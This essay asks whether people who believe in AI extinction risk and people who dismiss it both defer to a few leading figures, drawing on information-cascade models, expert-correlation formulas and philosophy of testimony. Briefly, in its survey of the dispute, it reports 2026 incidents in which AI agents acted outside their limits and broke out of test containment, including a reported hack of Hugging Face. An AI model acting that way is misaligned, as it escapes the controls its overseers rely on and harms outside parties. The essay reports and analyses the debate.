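# Do believers in AI risk and those who dismiss it both follow the herd?

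## The dispute over AI risk and the charge of following a few thinkers

AI researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to control it. Few people outside the field can check the technical arguments, so both camps have cited lists of experts who agree with them. Critics have long said that people who worry about the risk merely repeat a few founding thinkers. One could suspect the same of researchers who dismiss the risk.

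### The claim, its advocates and its opponents

In 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a well-known short version of the claim, the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It is a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". More than 300 AI scientists signed it, according to *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

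In a 2016 MIT Technology Review article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism by which AI could become dangerous. People give a machine an objective, and the machine is better than they are at finding ways to reach it. If the objective leaves out something they care about, the machine may pursue it in ways nobody foresaw, and by the time they notice, they may be unable to undo the result. This can happen even if the machine is neither malicious nor conscious. Dafoe and Russell credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960, and they name Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among others who pointed to the risks.

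Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the modern field to Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and whose writings many prominent safety researchers credit with drawing them in. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote a 2003 paper that popularized the "paperclip maximizer", a machine told to make paperclips that turns everything within reach into them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience, and in 2016 Russell founded a research center at Berkeley to work on the problem. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind the neural networks that today's AI runs on, publicly took up the cause only much later.

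Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun, who rejects the claim. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun told Fortune he has "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits. In one incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blames bad engineering. He says the agents did what their makers asked, and the closed test environments meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed".

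Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, calls extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, recalls that Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!* gives Hinton's estimate as above 50%. That is about five million times higher than Ng's, though Hinton's has no time limit.

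Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objecting that the frightening picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". On this view, a system can be excellent at solving problems and still have no aims of its own.

Such doubts were common in the field well before these three became the best-known skeptics. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI, reported "overall skepticism" about runaway self-improvement and large-scale loss of control, as Yampolskiy (2021) recounts in *AI Risk Skepticism*.

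### Believers, dismissers and everyone else

In this report, *believers* are people who think advanced AI carries a substantial risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. *Dismissers* are people who think this risk is negligible or not worth attention now. Many people have no settled view, and assigning them to either side causes a good deal of confusion.

Etzioni's own poll shows how easily a long forecast can be mistaken for dismissal of the risk. In 2016 Etzioni asked fellows of the AAAI when superintelligence would arrive, and published the results in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Russell answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni treated anything that distant as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so Russell, one of the most prominent believers in AI risk, was counted as evidence that experts see no threat. Dafoe and Russell protested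 that the poll had not asked about a threat. Someone who gives a long forecast is a dismisser only if they also conclude that nobody needs to worry yet.

When researchers don't mention extinction, their views on it are just as hard to infer. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that put an open question to more than 4,000 researchers: "What worries you most about AI?" The centre's answer to the question in its title is that the survey "suggests not". But a researcher who names disinformation has only identified their greatest worry. They might think extinction negligible, give it a one in twenty chance, or never have thought about it.

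Even outspoken people can be hard to place in either camp. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, dismissed as fantasy the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. In the same piece, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also says that AI is already doing harm and that many of its risks are real. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, calls current models the most powerful cyberweapons ever made, yet agrees with LeCun that weak containment explains the summer's break-ins. Dong Jing reports both of Gomez's remarks in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a roundup for a Chinese financial news site.

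"Mainstream machine learning", the large research community that builds programs which learn from data, is divided over AI risk. Its three Turing laureates of 2018 split two to one. Most of its members work in narrower fields, such as computer vision or pattern recognition, and Yampolskiy points out that knowing how to build such systems does not make someone an expert on their safety. The mood has also shifted. In 2015 The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* observed that the people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence". A decade or so later the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

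### The dispute in late 2026

Leading scientists remain openly divided. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning in a post that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post reached 150 million views, by Constantin's account. Bengio said that society should take such insiders very seriously, and Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within ten years was not unreasonable, as Dong reports. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a co-author of an influential early paper on AI safety, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Marcus, Ng and LeCun answered in public within about three weeks. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*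 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a November survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers can want a slowdown without expecting extinction, so the result does not show how many of them are believers.

Governments now discuss the risk too, and disagree about what to do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary's reply to calls for a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on November 30 that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wants other nations to agree that humans must always keep control, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will put this principle at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20, the group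 of major economies, in 2027.

### What it means to defer

Suppose a woman wants to skate on a lake. She drills a hole, measures four inches of clear ice and thinks it will hold. Her measurement is *first-order evidence*, meaning evidence about the ice itself rather than about who believes what and why. Her opinion is her *independent impression*, which is what she would believe from the arguments and evidence before taking account of anyone else's view.

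Then a neighbor who has fished the lake for thirty years tells her to stay off. If she stays off just because he says so, she *defers*, meaning she shifts her belief because someone else holds a different one, without checking his reasons. He might instead tell her that a spring feeds the far end of the lake. If she walks over and finds the ice there half as thick, her independent impression changes, and she has learned from him without deferring.

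In the dispute over AI, first-order evidence includes experiments on AI systems, the record of incidents and the arguments about how such systems will behave. Hinton's worry and LeCun's lack of it are evidence about who believes what. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!* calls Hinton's figure of more than 50% an "independent personal assessment", which suggests that it is an independent impression and not a figure he adjusted toward the views of calmer colleagues. Most published estimates come without a note on whether they were adjusted toward other people's views.

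Deferring is often sensible. The woman on the lake would be foolish to trust one drill hole over thirty winters of experience. Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), similarly argues that a newcomer who learns that a respected person has studied AI risk for years and thinks catastrophe very likely should probably give that some weight. Expert communities are often wrong, but they also have ways of catching their own mistakes, which is a second reason to defer, though it applies more to a whole field than to one person. *disciplined iconoclasm*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them in this respect to the stock market. Someone who wants to reject the experts' view therefore needs more than proof that experts are fallible. They need some reason to expect to fix an error that the community's own criticism would miss, without adding new ones.

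Deference causes trouble when people judge a claim by how many others believe it. If five more villagers warn the woman off the ice, their agreement should weigh heavily with her if each of them drilled a hole to check, but if they all heard it from the fisherman, she still has only his word.

### The charge and its mirror image

Critics say that Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked out the case for AI risk, a small community of friends and funders took it up, and most of today's believers accepted it from them without checking it. If so, the number of believers is much better evidence that the idea has spread than that it is true.

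Etzioni made an early version of this charge in 2016, when he wrote that alarming headlines about AI were "strongly influenced by the work of one man", Bostrom. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", referring to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the field. Transformer, which is funded mainly by a donor from that movement, describes safety researchers who live, work and socialize in the same few places, and warns of a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth".

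Some believers make a similar charge against their own side. *The problem of graceful deference*, an essay by a writer inside the field, describes a "distributed correlated failure, caused by deference" to Yudkowsky, and argues that people should say openly when they are passing on his opinion or the community's. But the essay criticizes the field's strategy, which it says put too much into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build the most dangerous systems. Someone can defer on strategy and still have a well-founded opinion about the risk.

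People who dismiss AI risk may also be following others. A machine learning researcher who has never read the case for AI risk may reject it because LeCun or Ng does, or because colleagues seem to find it silly. If many researchers do this, the number who are unworried is also weaker evidence than it appears. Yampolskiy comes close to making this argument in the paper, which lists "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" among the biased objections to AI risk, and complains that many commentators do not know the literature. But Yampolskiy is a committed believer who likens skepticism to climate change denial, and the paper puts more emphasis on conflicts of interest, such as careers and stock options that depend on building AI freely. Evidence of self-interest does not establish deference, because a researcher with a financial motive may still have reached a view independently.

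Some writers openly appeal to prominent skeptics. In 2015 Ramez Naam, who had worked on search at Microsoft, responded in Marginal Revolution to the fears of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. He pointed out that none of them was an AI researcher, then quoted people who were, starting with Etzioni. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with a "counter-list" of eminent researchers who were worried, but questioned whether "dueling lists of luminaries" gave a true picture of the disagreement. Both writers invited the public to defer to the researchers they listed, but this does not show that those researchers had deferred to anyone.

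This dispute matters most to people who belong to neither camp but still have to act. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which about eight in ten American adults said it is extremely or very important that their government keep AI under human control. The officials who would have to do this cannot all become experts first. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to judge the arguments rather than count how many people are on each side, which is good advice for anyone with the time and training. Everyone else has to decide whom to trust, and a legislator who has only heard believers accused of following a few thinkers will discount the experts who warn of AI risk and accept the views of those who dismiss it without question.

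Proving the charge against either side would not settle whether AI is dangerous. The villagers who got their warning from the fisherman may be right about the ice, but the woman would be wrong to count them as five more measurements. People can also end up in the villagers' position without being lazy or timid. Economists have shown that in an information cascade, a whole line of rational people can follow the first few and ignore what they know themselves.

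## How following others can produce agreement without knowledge

An information cascade occurs when a person's best choice, given what earlier people did, is the same whatever their own evidence shows. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) set out the standard model, and the economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar one the same year. Everyone in these models wants to be right and reasons without error, yet they can all end up wrong.

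### A worked example

In a hypothetical row of farms, each grower must order either a new variety of corn or the old one. One variety is better, and at the outset each is equally likely to be the better one. Each grower runs a small test that identifies the better variety two times in three, and the tests err independently of one another. The growers order in turn, and each sees the earlier orders but not anyone else's test results. Nobody learns which variety is better until all the orders are in.

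The first grower has only one test to go on, follows it, and is right two times in three. The second can work out the first grower's test result from the order. If the second test agrees with it, the second grower orders the same seed. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel out and the second grower tosses a coin. When the new seed is in fact the better one, the possibilities are these:

| First two tests | Probability | Orders |
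|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | Both new |
| First right, second wrong | 2/9 | Both new (1/9) or one of each (1/9) |
| First wrong, second right | 2/9 | Both old (1/9) or one of each (1/9) |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | Both old |

So the first two growers both order the better seed with probability 5/9, both order the worse seed with probability 2/9, and order different seeds with probability 2/9.

Suppose a third grower has seen two orders for the new seed, but her own test favors the old one. The probability of two such orders is 5/9 if the new seed is better and 2/9 if it is worse, so they favor the new seed by 5 to 2. Her test favors the old seed by 2 to 1. Together, these give odds of 5 to 4 for the new seed, or a 56% chance that it is better, so she should order it despite her test. She would also have ordered it, with more confidence, if her test had favored it. She is in a cascade because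 her order is the same whatever her test shows.

The fourth grower can follow this reasoning and knows that the third grower's order reveals nothing about that grower's test. The fourth therefore has what the third had, two informative orders and one private test, and the same arithmetic gives the same answer for the fourth and every later grower.

If the first two growers split, their tests cancel out and the third starts afresh. Each new pair has a 2/9 chance of not starting a cascade, so the chance that ten growers pass without one is about 1 in 1,800. Right cascades outnumber wrong ones by 5 to 2, so about 71% of cascades are right. For tests of any accuracy *p*, Bikhchandani and colleagues give the probability of ending in a right cascade as *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

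A grower who ignored the neighbors and trusted one test would be right 67% of the time, so watching everyone else adds less than five percentage points. Yet if a hundred growers could see one another's test results, the majority of those results would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Together, the growers have enough information to be almost certain, but they use hardly any of it. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares the accuracy people gain by watching others' choices with what they would gain by seeing all the private evidence. With tests that are right two times in three, they get one seventh of the possible gain. Even with very accurate tests, they get less than half.

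*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a starker case. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. The prior probability that A is better is 51%, and each person also has a private hint, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the hints favor B, but the person whose hint favors A chooses first. The second person's hint cancels the first person's, so she chooses A because of its slight prior advantage. The third person learns nothing from her choice and also chooses A, as does everyone after. All hundred eat at A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

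The second diner did what was best for herself. If she had followed her own hint instead, the third would have gone to B, and so would everybody else. Banerjee calls the harm her choice does to the others a "herd externality" and shows that a large group can do better if its first few members cannot see what anyone else chose.

### Why a long cascade is weak evidence

Suppose a thousand growers in a row have ordered the new seed. A visitor might find this overwhelming, but only the first two orders depended on anybody's test. The chance that the new seed is better is 5/7, just as it was when two growers had ordered. *A cascade's length adds no evidence.*

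For the same reason, *a small amount of new public information can overturn a cascade*. Suppose the county publishes one more test, no more accurate than any grower's own, and it favors the old seed. The odds for the new seed fall from 5 to 2 to 5 to 4. The next grower whose private test also favors the old seed faces odds of 8 to 5 against the new one and orders the old. A grower whose test favors the new seed still orders the new. Orders depend on private tests again, so later growers can learn from earlier orders. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public test slightly weaker than a private one is enough to overturn a cascade, however many people have already joined.

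The row may then settle on the same seed again, so one piece of news does not guarantee a correction, but repeated news makes one likely. The same authors calculate that when private tests are right 75% of the time and there is no public news, the thousandth person is in a cascade on the right choice 81% of the time. One public test per thousand people, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

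They also describe a possible real case. In a New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers who planted a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the hybrid tasted worse. This fits the model only loosely, because the villagers could harvest and eat the corn, which gave them much better evidence than one more noisy test.

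A better-informed leader can make the group less accurate. If everyone knows that the first grower's test is slightly more accurate than the rest, a second grower with a contrary test no longer faces a tie and follows the first. So does everyone else, so the whole row's choice depends on one test and is right about 67% of the time instead of 71%. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones. Some courts, including those of the US Navy, still vote in a similar order.

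### What happened when people played the game

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one holding two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other holding one "a" and two "b"s. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and six participants in turn each drew one ball in private, put it back, and announced a guess about which urn it came from. A correct guess earned money. A single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three, so the participants were in a similar position to the growers. In this design, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses were lopsided enough to make following them rational.

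Matching guesses can still mislead an observer. A participant who follows the crowd against a weak private signal might have gone against the crowd if that signal had been stronger, in which case private evidence still matters. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore elicited participants' beliefs as well as recording their choices.

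*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), the largest early comparison of such experiments, suggests that people follow others less than they should. It pooled 13 studies, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. A player who wants to win should abandon a private signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds against the signal were worse than 2 to 1. In the third grower's place, with odds of only 5 to 4 against the test, the average player would have stuck with it and no cascade would have started.

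Later work found a smaller bias. Weizsäcker had estimated from the data how often private signals were right, although the experimenters had fixed those rates and told the players what they were. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) used the true rates to reanalyze a largely overlapping set of experiments. Players seemed to go against their own signal once it had a 61% chance of being wrong, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When following others was the better choice, they did so 60% of the time rather than 44%, and they earned 87% of what perfect play would have brought. The researchers also report one experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias nearly disappeared.

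How much people overrate their own evidence is therefore unsettled. But the pooled experiments give little support to the idea that people readily abandon their own evidence to follow others. Players followed their own signal 92% of the time when it was the better guide.

Some stubbornness helps everyone else. If growers who face a tie always went with their own test instead of tossing a coin, two matching orders would mean two matching tests, and 80% of cascades would be right instead of 71%. It is less clear that people are this stubborn in disputes about technology. A participant holding a ball knows exactly how strong that evidence is, but someone with a vague sense that an argument about AI is flawed doesn't, and might give in to a crowd of experts much sooner.

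The 2021 review also cites research from outside the laboratory, which found that kidney transplant patients turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. The next patient can see that a kidney was refused, but the reason may have applied only to the person who refused it.

### Other reasons why people agree

Agreement has many causes, and most of them are not cascades. Five matter for the dispute over AI.

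People may conform *for the sake of their reputation*. A fund manager who doubts a popular investment may buy it anyway, because clients will think a manager who copies well-regarded colleagues is able too. Unlike a grower in a cascade, who copies the neighbors because they may know something, the manager would stop copying if clients weren't watching. Such agreement also tends to become more stable as it spreads, since a lone dissenter stands out more in a larger crowd, whereas a cascade stays as fragile as when it began.

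An *availability cascade* combines both motives with people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how a striking event gets people talking, which makes the danger easier to call to mind and therefore more plausible, which leads to more talk. Some people sincerely learn from what others appear to believe, while others go along to avoid disapproval. Activists, companies and officials can start the process deliberately.

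One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, that began leaking in the late 1970s. As Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020) retells it, officials measured the chemicals and found the leaks too small to harm anyone's health, but the dump became a national scare. Kuran and Sunstein do not think all availability cascades are bad. Some draw attention to real problems that the public had long ignored, so identifying a cascade does not show that the danger is imaginary.

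In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group privately hold a view but think that most of the others do not. The usual example is a lecture that nobody understands. When the lecturer asks for questions, each student keeps quiet for fear of looking slow, and takes the others' silence as a sign that they have understood. An anonymous poll would end this false appearance of agreement. In a cascade, by contrast, people sincerely think they are making the better choice. The two can reinforce each other. A newcomer who mistakes silence for agreement may sincerely adopt a view that hardly anyone in the room holds.

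*Selection* produces agreement without any influence. Nearly all members of a mountaineering club think climbing is worth the risk, because people who think otherwise never joined. Each member may have reached this opinion alone, before meeting the others. The club's opinion still isn't a good guide, because it leaves out the people who weighed the same risks and stayed at home. Once like-minded people gather, they also influence one another, which makes it hard to tell how much of their agreement they brought with them.

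Finally, people may agree because they have each seen *the same good evidence*. Ten doctors look at an X-ray of a snapped forearm, and all ten say that the arm is broken, without deferring to one another. From outside, this kind of agreement can look just like a cascade. But all ten opinions could be wrong if the X-ray belonged to a different patient.

These causes can overlap within a community, and even within one person. A student might join a research group because its outlook appealed to her, read good evidence there, and keep quiet about her remaining doubts.

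### Where beliefs about AI break the model

The growers see only one another's orders, but people who argue about AI also exchange reasons. Bostrom wrote a book setting out the case for concern, and Etzioni published an objection. If everyone could see all the private evidence, shared information would keep growing and people late in the line would almost always be right. Published arguments move the dispute in that direction, but only for readers who study them and can judge them. A busy researcher who knows only that Hinton is worried and LeCun isn't has seen their conclusions but not their reasons, like a grower who sees other growers' orders but not their tests.

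The growers must also choose one seed or the other, while beliefs about AI come in degrees. If each grower posted a probability instead of placing an order, the first would post 67% or 33% for the new seed. After a 67%, the second would post 80% if the tests agreed and 50% if they did not. Anyone could then work out both test results from the two numbers, so no information would be lost. Banerjee likewise says that the herding in his own model disappears if people announce their best estimate of some quantity and their choices reveal everything they know.

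Hinton's "above 50%" and Ng's one in 10 million are numerical estimates, but much of the public record is less precise. A researcher either signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 or did not, and a signature does not show whether the signer puts the risk of extinction at 5% or 60%. When people reduce their opinions to a yes or no, they recreate the conditions in which cascades form.

A third difference is that people can change their minds about AI risk, whereas each grower orders only once. Hinton and Bengio took up the cause late in long careers. New systems and incidents also keep arriving, much like the county's published tests, and in the model a steady supply of independent public evidence eventually leads everyone to the right choice. That is only moderately reassuring here. The growers' tests bear directly on their question, and a harvest settles it, but an AI incident bears on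 the risk of extinction only through an argument about what it means. LeCun, for example, took this summer's break-ins as a sign of bad engineering, while others saw a warning. If the believers are right, the extinction that would prove it would come too late to correct anybody.

Researchers also have a motive that the growers lack, because science rewards people for being first. Banerjee considers a version of his model in which the first person to find the right answer wins a larger prize, and he gives academia as the natural example. The prize encourages people to act on their own evidence. But unless it is very large, so many people eventually choose the same answer that a rational person gives up the chance of the prize and joins them.

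The model assumes that people declare their views in order, which AI researchers do not do. But Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that similar results hold when people see only the last few choices or a running total, and a headline about what most experts think is a running total.

A strict cascade, in which people ignore their private evidence, is therefore unlikely to describe either believers or dismissers. Milder versions are more plausible. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect that in more realistic settings learning may slow down instead of stopping, while people's choices still become very similar. If a thousand researchers each rely partly on their colleagues, their agreement would reflect more evidence than the first two growers had, but much less than a thousand separate tests would provide.

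## What the agreement of people who share a source is worth

When people rely on one another, the worth of their agreement depends on how much they tend to make the same errors, and we can calculate that worth with a short formula.

### How many opinions a group is worth

Suppose sixty surveyors measure the same field. Their small individual errors mostly cancel out in the average. But if they all use the same stretched measuring chain, every result is off in the same direction, and adding another hundred surveyors with that chain would not correct the average.

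In this example, the correlation between the surveyors' errors, written ρ (rho), is the share of the variance in each surveyor's error that comes from the chain. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, everyone makes the same error, so one surveyor would have done as well as sixty.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources would be as informative as a given number of dependent ones. For *n* equally accurate people, where every pair's errors have the same correlation ρ, the answer is:

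**effective number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

If each person's error has variance σ², the average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/*m*. The average of *n* estimates whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

As the group grows, its effective number approaches 1/ρ, as Clemen and Winkler also showed. If ρ is 0.3, a crowd of any size is worth at most about 3.3 independent people. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, call the formula's result surprising because another expert with correlated views usually adds very little.

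Suppose that 59 believers in AI risk all agree, and that 2,778 machine learning researchers all dismiss the risk. The group sizes come from two real surveys, but the unanimity is invented. The correlations are also invented, because nobody has measured ρ for either side.

| ρ among believers | ρ among dismissers | 59 believers are worth | 2,778 dismissers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
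| 0.05 | 0.05 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 15 | 3.3 |

There are 47 times as many dismissers as believers, but this hardly matters when ρ is the same for both. When ρ differs, the group with the lower value counts for much more. Even a small difference can offset the dismissers' greater numbers. If ρ is 0.05 for the believers and 0.07 for the dismissers, the 2,778 dismissers are worth about 14 independent opinions and the 59 believers about 15.

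A group's size matters more when ρ is very small. If ρ is 0.01 for both groups, the believers are worth 37 independent opinions and the dismissers 97. Even this correlation, which most people would call negligible, reduces the larger group's worth to less than 5% of its headcount.

The formula is only a rough guide to real communities, where cliques and rivalries mean that some pairs of people share far more than others. Members also differ in how much they know. An effective number of three means three opinions of the same quality as those in the group, and three well-informed opinions can be worth more than twenty poor ones. The formula applies to numerical estimates, but much of the public record on AI risk consists of signatures and remarks to journalists.

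Measuring ρ is even harder, because it concerns people's errors, which can't be known without the right answer. In other fields, the right answer eventually becomes known. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at Time magazine forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These are correlations between judgments, which can also agree because they are accurate, so they may overstate how correlated the experts' errors were. Still, they make it hard to believe that ρ is close to zero in any field whose members read the same papers.

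Those experts could have agreed without copying one another. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each judge weighs the same set of clues and adds some random error. The judges' estimates are more closely correlated when the clues overlap, when there are more clues, and when the judges have learned to weigh them in similar ways. A high ρ therefore does not show that people deferred, because shared data and training can produce it too. Even a community free of deference can be worth only a handful of independent opinions.

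### A follower who would agree either way

The formula describes a whole group, but the charge against believers and dismissers concerns individuals who took their view from someone else. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) considers how an outsider should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many others support each one. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as accurate as the guru, but Goldman shows that their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

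How strongly evidence supports a claim depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a fisherman by a frozen lake warns people off 80% of the time when the ice is unsafe and 20% of the time when it is safe. His warning is then four times as likely if the ice is unsafe. A woman who thought the ice was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should, after hearing his warning, think there is an 80% chance that it is unsafe.

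Next she hears the same warning from his nephew. She should multiply the fisherman's ratio of 4 by a second ratio:

**P(nephew agrees | fisherman warns and ice is unsafe) / P(nephew agrees | fisherman warns and ice is safe)**

If the nephew repeats everything his uncle says, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and she stays at 80%. If he passes on only half of the warnings, but is no more likely to pass on the correct ones than the false ones, the ratio is 0.5/0.5 and he still adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of the leader.

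A villager who walks out to look at the ice is more useful. If she backs the fisherman 90% of the time when he is right and 45% of the time when he is wrong, her ratio is 2. Her agreement then brings the odds that he is right to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A second fisherman in her place, as good as the first and working separately, would have brought the probability to 94%.

Goldman describes two ways in which a person who agrees with a leader can add evidence. The person can reach the same conclusion independently, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or the person can listen to the leader's reasons, think of objections the leader never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. Someone who first met the case for AI risk in Bostrom's book may have done the second, and so may someone who first heard the case against it from Ng.

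Goldman grants that an outsider may often presume scientists are at least partly independent, since they are supposed to criticize one another. But when both sides have sizable numbers, he thinks the outsider often has no good reason to side with the larger one. A smaller group can carry more weight if its members are more reliable or more independent. For example, Goldman would not advise anyone to switch to creationism if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary biologists.

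### Followers who choose whom to trust

Some philosophers think this treats followers too harshly. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold, that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that siding with the larger number of experts is defensible within limits. Lackey (2013) argues that an opinion can add support even when it depends entirely on someone else's.

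In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains Lackey's reasoning with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer to a problem, while Beth and Chad give the opposite one. All three are about equally good at logic, but Chad copied from Beth. If he checked her work first, her answer has passed a check that Anna's has not. If he didn't check it but did consider whether Beth was reliable, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is. His agreement adds no evidence only if he copied blindly, and Lackey says this would make him an irrational thinker and no longer Beth's equal.

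Chad can add evidence without looking at the problem, as the lake example shows. Suppose the woman has just met the fisherman and thinks he is equally likely to be an expert, who judges the ice correctly 90% of the time, or a blowhard, who is right half the time. His warning alone raises her estimate of the chance that the ice is unsafe from 50% to 70%. Then she learns that a neighbor trusts him. The neighbor has never examined the ice, but trusts 80% of experts and only 20% of blowhards, so her estimate rises to 82%.

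This neighbor passes Goldman's test. She is more likely to repeat a true warning than a false one, because she is more likely to trust people who tend to give true ones. So Lackey's case counts against dismissing all followers, but it is compatible with Goldman's ratio as long as the listener is unsure how reliable the leader is.

However, such followers can add only so much. A hundred neighbors who are good judges of character could make the woman certain that the fisherman is an expert, but experts are right 90% of the time, so she could never be more than 90% confident in what he says. The neighbors may also all be judging him by the same sign. Researchers who trust LeCun because he won the Turing Award are relying on the same prize as believers who trust Hinton because he won it too, and the prize gives nobody a reason to prefer one laureate to the other.

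Barnett accepts much of Lackey's argument but keeps the older view that some opinions add nothing, even when careful and rational people hold them. In his deliberately absurd example, Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, while millions of other people judge it by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If Dawn judges a passing chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker who knows all this should be undecided, because one of two equally good methods has failed and the onlooker can't tell which.

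The millions could agree without following one another because they used the same method. Barnett therefore proposes a test based on prediction. One opinion depends completely on another if an outsider who learned the second could have predicted the first with certainty. The less predictable the first opinion was, the more it can add. The test applies to both sides of the AI debate. Suppose that thousands of researchers each conclude, from daily work with clumsy and unreliable programs, that such programs could never get out of control, or that hundreds of believers are each convinced by the same argument about badly specified objectives. Each of them may have thought it through alone, but if anybody could have guessed the next person's answer, hearing it was not very informative.

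### Voters with an opinion leader

The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of people is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their chances of being right are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, reports that when each voter is right just 51% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time in a group of 250 voters and 98% of the time in a group of 10,000.

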